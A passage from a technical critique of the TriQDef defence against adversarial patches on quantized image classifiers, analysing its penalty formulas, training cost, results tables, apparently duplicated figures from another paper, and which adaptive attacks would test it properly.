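Both pattern measures also ignore the gradient's sign. A gradient and its exact opposite have the same edge strengths, and HOG in its usual form treats opposite directions as the same. Two opposite gradients therefore score 1 on both pattern measures, although their cosine similarity is −1. If two networks had opposite gradients, an attacker who followed the first network's gradient would make the second network harder to fool. The paper's appendix estimates transferability by adding the three similarities, and the sum would still be positive in this case.

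The networks' internal features gave similar results. On patched ImageNet images, edge overlap was 0.80 to 1.00 between the 5-bit and 4-bit networks but only 0.17 to 0.73 between the 32-bit network and the quantized ones. The second comparison is the relevant one when a patch is transferred from a 32-bit network to a quantized one on a device. The scores were much the same on clean images, so the similarity isn't specific to patches. Networks that recognise the same objects probably detect many of the same edges.

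### Scores that training can lower

A pixel either is an edge or isn't, so edge overlap has the same problem as rounding: its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Guesmi and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a steep curve,

$$S(A) = \sigma\big(100\,(A - \tau)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $A$ is the edge strength and $\tau$ is the strength that 85% of the pixels fall below. Each pixel gets a value between 0 and 1. They then compare two maps with a soft version of the Dice score:

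$$\text{SoftDice}(A, B) = \frac{2 \sum A B}{\sum A + \sum B + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take two maps of four pixels, $A$ = (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0) and $B$ = (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0).

1. The products are 0.80, 0.18, 0.07 and 0, which add up to 1.05.
2. The values in $A$ add up to 2.0 and those in $B$ to 1.7.
3. The score is 2 × 1.05 / 3.7, or 0.57.

With a cut-off at 0.5, $A$ has edges at the first and second pixels and $B$ at the first and third, so the IoU is 1/3. If $B$'s third value drops from 0.7 to 0.6, the IoU stays at 1/3 but the soft score rises to 0.58, which gives training a gradient to follow. Similar smoothing makes HOG differentiable.

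The soft score doesn't always track the score it replaces. For binary maps, an IoU of $I$ corresponds to a Dice score of $2I/(1+I)$. In one layer, the IoU between the 32-bit and 5-bit networks was 0.74, equivalent to a Dice score of 0.85, but the soft score was 0.27. In the next layer, the IoU was 0.28, equivalent to a Dice score of 0.44, but the soft score was 0.62. The two measures rank these layers in opposite order, so lowering the penalty doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap that Guesmi and colleagues blame for attacks transferring between networks.

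### The two penalties

The Feature Disalignment Penalty compares the features of a patched image at every pair of bit-widths $b_i$ and $b_j$ and in several early and middle layers $l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDP}} = \sum_l \sum_{b_i \ne b_j} \Big[\alpha\, \text{SoftDice}\big(S(E_i^l), S(E_j^l)\big) + \beta \cos\big(H_i^l, H_j^l\big)\Big]$$

$E$ is the edge map, $H$ is the soft HOG list, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. For a pair with an edge score of 0.57 and a texture score of 0.80, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.80, or about 1.09.

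The Gradient Perceptual Dissonance Penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPDP}}$, applies the same comparison to the input gradients. For each bit-width, the program computes the gradient of the loss on the patched image with respect to each pixel. It then differentiates the penalty through those gradients to compute the weight updates.

As printed, the gradient penalty leaves out the curve $S$ and puts the raw edge strengths into the Dice formula, so the score depends on how large the gradients are. Two identical maps score 1 if every entry is 1, but only 0.01 if every entry is 0.01. Training could lower this part of the penalty by shrinking the gradients, which would mask them from an attacker without making the network safer. The code may rescale the maps first, which would prevent this.

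The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDP}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPDP}}$$

where the first two terms are the cross-entropy on clean and patched images, averaged over the bit-widths in use. Half of each batch carries patches. Without its penalties, TriQDef is therefore patch-based adversarial training (PBAT) at several bit-widths. The patches come from a pool that Guesmi and colleagues made in advance on the full-precision network, with varied sizes, positions and target classes. They don't adapt as the defended network improves, unlike the patches in the original PBAT.

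The printed weights can't be quite right either. Five bit-widths form 20 ordered pairs, so with three layers the feature penalty has 60 terms of roughly 1 each. Their sum, multiplied by the weight of 0.8, is about 48, whereas a network that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The penalty would be far larger than the classification loss, so the code presumably averages the terms.

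Some pairs of bit-widths will also be hard to make disagree. All bit-widths share the same weights, and rounding these to 8 bits barely changes them, so the 8-bit and 32-bit features should be nearly the same. To make them differ, training would have to find weights that greatly amplify small rounding errors, which would probably reduce accuracy at 8 bits.

### Adding the lower bit-widths in stages

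Coarse rounding makes early training unstable, so TriQDef starts with 32 and 8 bits and adds 5, 4 and 2 bits later. Before adding a bit-width, it runs a few calibration passes to set that bit-width's quantization ranges. Each bit-width has its own scales, but every update changes the weights they all share. Training lasts 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 120 on ImageNet, though Guesmi and colleagues don't say when they add each bit-width.

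The TriQDef paper reports that the method takes 1.47 times as long as ordinary quantization-aware training (QAT) on CIFAR-10 and 1.60 times as long on ImageNet, and uses 17% to 23% more memory. The paper describes PBAT as more resource-intensive, but on ImageNet PBAT took 1.53 times as long as QAT, slightly less than TriQDef.

These ratios are plausible only if the QAT baseline also trained at all five bit-widths, since each bit-width needs its own passes through the network. A developer who wants a single 8-bit network would then need roughly seven or eight times the usual training compute.

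### Results on four attacks

The table gives attack success rates (ASR), first on seen patches and then on unseen ones. Unseen patches have a size, position or generating bit-width that did not occur in training.

| Attack | Dataset | PBAT, 2-bit | TriQDef, 2-bit | TriQDef, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN | CIFAR-10 | 39.7 / 65.3 | 26.2 / 27.3 | 32.4 / 35.6 |
| GAP | CIFAR-10 | 37.9 / 63.2 | 17.2 / 25.5 | 29.7 / 32.5 |
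| PatchAttack | CIFAR-10 | 49.7 / 70.1 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 43.2 / 46.1 |
| DPR | CIFAR-10 | 43.2 / 68.4 | 28.8 / 29.6 | 35.4 / 42.7 |
| LAVAN | ImageNet | 37.1 / 64.6 | 28.5 / 30.7 | 35.0 / 37.1 |
| GAP | ImageNet | 35.4 / 62.1 | 23.1 / 32.9 | 33.2 / 39.4 |
| PatchAttack | ImageNet | 50.1 / 67.8 | 25.1 / 28.4 | 47.2 / 49.5 |
| DPR | ImageNet | 48.5 / 67.9 | 35.3 / 35.2 | 45.6 / 48.1 |

TriQDef has a lower ASR than PBAT in every row, and at 2 bits its ASR on unseen patches is 29 to 47 points lower. At 2 bits, TriQDef's ASR rises by less than 4 points on unseen patches, except for GAP, where it rises by 8.3 and 9.8 points. Guesmi and colleagues mention an increase of 2.1 points for GAP on CIFAR-10, but their table shows a larger increase at every bit-width.

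Unseen patches seem to be a fairer test of TriQDef than of QADT-R. TriQDef's patch pool comes only from the 32-bit network, so patches made at lower precisions are new to it.

On clean images, TriQDef matches ordinary QAT exactly at 32 bits and loses 1.2 to 2.4 points at lower precisions. That fits the "around 2%" in the introduction to *TriQDef*, but a later passage claims a difference of less than 1%. With 2-bit clean accuracy of 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and the ASR for seen LAVAN patches, robust accuracy is about 56%. (As with QADT-R, the ASR must cover only images that the network first classified correctly.)

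The paper lists 8 bits among the training precisions but gives no 8-bit results for TriQDef. This is a serious gap in a defence for edge devices, because many integer-only chips run 8-bit networks.

### QADT-R has lower published scores

QADT-R beats TriQDef in all 16 of the LAVAN comparisons that the two papers share, by 1.7 to 8.4 points. These are the ASR figures at 2 bits, including those from QADT-R's ablation (the test that removes parts of the method):

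| Dataset | Patches | TriQDef | QADT-R, main results | QADT-R, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Seen | 26.2% | 19.3% | 31.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Unseen | 27.3% | 21.0% | 33.9% |
| ImageNet | Seen | 28.5% | 21.8% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | Unseen | 30.7% | 23.7% | 37.9% |

Whether TriQDef or QADT-R is the better defence at 2 bits therefore depends on which of the two QADT-R results is right. Their clean accuracies are close, with TriQDef 0.7 to 2.1 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and within a point of QADT-R on ImageNet.

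Guesmi and colleagues don't compare TriQDef with their own earlier defence or cite it, though they reuse many of the baseline figures from that work. As with DWQ, some results they previously reported as 8-bit are now listed as 5-bit, including PBAT's 46.7% and 73.7% on CIFAR-10.

### Ablation figures from another defence

The TriQDef ablation removes one penalty at a time. Without the feature penalty, the 2-bit ASR under LAVAN rises from 26.2% to 55.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.5% to 52.1% on ImageNet. Without the gradient penalty, it rises to 37.6% and 42.5%. Taken at face value, both penalties help, and the feature penalty helps more.

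The four ImageNet figures that reappear in reverse order from QADT-R's ablation are part of a larger pattern. The other 12 figures without the gradient penalty match QADT-R's in the same way, except that TriQDef's are exactly 10 points higher:

| Dataset and patches | QADT-R at 2, 4, 8 and 32 bits | TriQDef at 32, 5, 4 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seen | 33.2, 31.7, 29.4, 27.6 | 43.2, 41.7, 39.4, 37.6 |
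| CIFAR-10, unseen | 38.8, 36.9, 33.7, 31.8 | 48.8, 46.9, 43.7, 41.8 |
| ImageNet, seen | 38.6, 36.8, 34.2, 32.5 | 48.6, 46.8, 44.2, 42.5 |
| ImageNet, unseen | 42.6, 40.8, 37.5, 35.6 | 42.6, 40.8, 37.5, 35.6 |

The pattern also accounts for an odd result on ImageNet, where unseen patches appear less effective than seen ones because the last row lacks the extra 10 points. Guesmi and colleagues give no explanation. Whatever the cause, these rows can't be treated as evidence about the gradient penalty.

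The overlap also extends to the main results. TriQDef's ASR on ImageNet with seen patches is 35.0%, 33.1%, 31.1% and 28.5% from 32 bits down to 2. QADT-R's ablation has three of the same values, with 35.0% at 2 bits, 33.1% at 4 bits and 28.5% at 32 bits. Three matches are weaker evidence of a mix-up than sixteen, but they make the ImageNet results harder to trust.

The rows without the feature penalty are identical for seen and unseen patches at every bit-width on both datasets, although two sets of patches should give slightly different results. This version also does much worse than PBAT on seen patches at 2 bits (55.9% against 39.7%), even though it still trains on patched images with the correct labels.

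Guesmi and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, which would remove both penalties at once. That test would leave patch training at several bit-widths and show whether disagreement adds anything to it. They say they removed each component, but they report no test without the staged schedule.

### The method changed but the results did not

In the August 2025 version, Guesmi and colleagues describe a different method. The total loss has no cross-entropy term for patched images, so the network is not trained on the correct labels for those images. Each lower-precision model starts from the checkpoint of a higher-precision one, whereas in the ICLR version they say they copy no weights. Training also uses a simpler quantizer and four bit-widths instead of five, leaving out 8 bits.

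However, TriQDef's LAVAN and GAP figures and its clean accuracies are all the same in both versions. Guesmi and colleagues may have corrected the description without changing the experiments. If they changed the method, they don't seem to have rerun the tests.

The ImageNet patches shrank from 64 by 64 pixels to 50 by 50, and the results were again identical. The larger size covers 8% of a 224 by 224 image, which fits the "noise percentage" of 0.08 in the group's earlier tests.

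Guesmi and colleagues first reported PatchAttack results of 43.20% at 32 bits and 25.40% at 5 bits for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In the ICLR version, they list the same two figures under CIFAR-10 and give new ones for ImageNet.

### Accuracy figures and loss weights that don't fit

The ImageNet accuracies are hard to interpret. Guesmi and colleagues report 85.2% clean accuracy for a 32-bit ResNet-34 without saying how they measured it. This network normally has a top-1 accuracy of about 73% and a top-5 accuracy of about 91%, so 85.2% matches neither. A small or unusually easy sample might explain it.

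The comparison with Jedi and DiffPure raises the same question. In it, a ResNet-50 with TriQDef has 78.3% accuracy under LAVAN at 32 bits, which is higher than the 76.07% that Nagel and colleagues measured for an ordinary ResNet-50 with no attack.

It is also unclear which loss weights produced the results. The main text of *TriQDef* sets the edge weight $\alpha$ to 0.5 and the texture weight $\beta$ to 1 and refers to the appendix for the reasons. These are some of the appendix results, which it labels as CIFAR-10 accuracies:

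| Setting | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 2-bit | LAVAN, 32-bit | LAVAN, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 1 | 84.2% | 77.8% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| $\alpha$ = 1, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 85.2% | 72.5% | 54.86% | 52.7% |
| Default penalty weights, 0.8 and 0.5 | 85.2% | 72.5% | 54.86% | 52.7% |

The row with the default penalty weights matches $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, but the main text swaps these values. The appendix text also favours $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5.

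The last two rows probably don't show CIFAR-10 results. Their clean accuracies equal TriQDef's on ImageNet at all four bit-widths. Multiplying those accuracies by one minus the ImageNet ASR gives 55.4% at 32 bits and 51.8% at 2 bits, close to the accuracies listed under LAVAN. If some rows come from ImageNet and others from CIFAR-10, the table can't show which weights work best.

### Does disagreement explain the protection?

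If disagreement between bit-widths stops patches, TriQDef should help most when the patch and the network have different precisions. Patches made at 32 bits should still work fairly well on the 32-bit network and fail mainly on the others. Guesmi and colleagues report enough results to check this. Each cell gives the ASR under LAVAN without and then with TriQDef:

| Network | Dataset | 32-bit | Share left | 2-bit | Share left |
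|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 86.43 / 32.4 | 37% | 73.08 / 26.2 | 36% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 87.17 / 29.34 | 34% | 76.67 / 21.20 | 28% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 89.01 / 28.77 | 32% | 79.20 / 19.6 | 25% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 99.93 / 33.50 | 34% | 55.42 / 27.40 | 49% |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88.35 / 29.53 | 33% | 49.25 / 23.50 | 48% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 87.24 / 30.11 | 35% | 50.78 / 21.39 | 42% |

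At 32 bits, where there is no gap in precision, TriQDef already removes about two-thirds of the patch's effect. At 2 bits it removes somewhat more on two of the CIFAR-10 networks but clearly less on ImageNet. Something other than disagreement between bit-widths must therefore account for most of the protection, and training on patched images is the obvious candidate. If the test patches came from an undefended 32-bit network, the mismatch between that network and the defended one would also help at every bit-width.

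Guesmi and colleagues measured similarity across bit-widths only to motivate the defence. They report no similarity scores for the trained TriQDef networks, so it isn't known whether the penalties reduced the similarity. Their heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence the network's answer, highlight the same regions at 32, 5, 4 and 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalties do no harm, but it also means that the same parts of the image still influence the answer most at all four precisions.

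The theoretical argument also has a gap. Guesmi and colleagues say that similar features are sufficient for a patch to transfer, and that the feature penalty breaks this condition. But breaking a sufficient condition doesn't rule out transfer, because two networks can process a patched image quite differently and both get it wrong.

Earlier work on ensembles also tried to make networks disagree. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) introduced a defence against transfer attacks that penalises networks when their gradients point the same way. *TRS* (2021) proved upper and lower bounds on transferability and found that dissimilar gradients guarantee low transfer only if the networks are also smooth, meaning their gradients change little near each image.

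Without smoothness, gradients that differ at the original image may agree a short distance away, and a patch changes pixel values by a large amount. TriQDef has no term that encourages smoothness, and it penalises similar patterns instead of similar directions, so the guarantee from *TRS* doesn't apply to it.

### A patch made for the device itself

Disagreement between bit-widths makes a patch optimised at one bit-width less useful against a network at another, but it does not limit a patch optimised on the deployed network. For example, an 8-bit and a 4-bit network could disagree so completely that one patch always fools the first and never the second, while another does the opposite. Neither patch would transfer, but anyone who has the device could still fool its network every time.

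An attacker may not need the device to copy the network on it. TriQDef uses the same stored weights for every bit-width, so anyone who obtains the 32-bit version can round its weights, set the quantization ranges with a small sample of images, and get a close copy. The defence against transfer therefore matters mainly when the attacker has neither version and has to work from an unrelated network.

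The ICLR version does describe a procedure that could test this. It optimises a patch over $K$ random draws, each with its own position, geometric distortion and bit-width $b_k$:

$$P \leftarrow \Pi\left(P + \eta \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_P \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_{b_k}(x_{\text{adv}}^{(k)}), y\big)\right)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ keeps the patch within the allowed pixel values. Setting every $b_k$ to the device's own bit-width would turn this into an attack on the deployed network. Guesmi and colleagues say they consider the procedure for "ablation studies and adaptive settings", and that training with it strengthens robustness to adaptive attacks, but they report no results for it, either as an attack or as a training method.

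Instead, Guesmi and colleagues call PatchAttack adaptive because it chooses the patch's texture and position by querying a network. The choice of network matters, and they report running the attack on the full-precision model, with 9,500 queries and a patch covering 6% of the image, before transferring the patch to the 5-bit model.

The results suggest that it matters which network PatchAttack queried. On CIFAR-10, PatchAttack succeeds more often than LAVAN against TriQDef at 32 bits (43.2% against 32.4%) but less often at 5 bits (25.4% against 30.2%). If PatchAttack queried the defended 32-bit network, the 43.2% comes from a direct attack and the 25.4% from a transferred one. A direct attack at 5 bits might then do about as well as the one at 32 bits. If PatchAttack queried an undefended network, all of its results are transfer results.

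Even a test with an adaptive attack wouldn't necessarily show that TriQDef is robust. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences in 2020, including one that trained an ensemble to be diverse. Nearly all of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack designed for another defence. TriQDef needs the same direct test as QADT-R, and that test should be repeated with a gradient-free attack in case the gradient penalty has made the gradients small or misleading.

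The copying attack from Huckelberry and colleagues would be another useful test, because it trains a substitute on the device's outputs. A substitute that copies the 8-bit version directly has no precision gap to overcome, so disagreement with the other bit-widths should give little protection.

No independent group seems to have replicated TriQDef or attacked it. The project page of Guesmi and colleagues has the abstract, contributions and citation, but no link to code. Peer review at ICLR was also less thorough than usual that year. After a data leak, ICLR (2026) froze discussion of all submissions, reset the review scores to their values before the authors replied, and gave each paper a new area chair to judge how the discussion would have ended.
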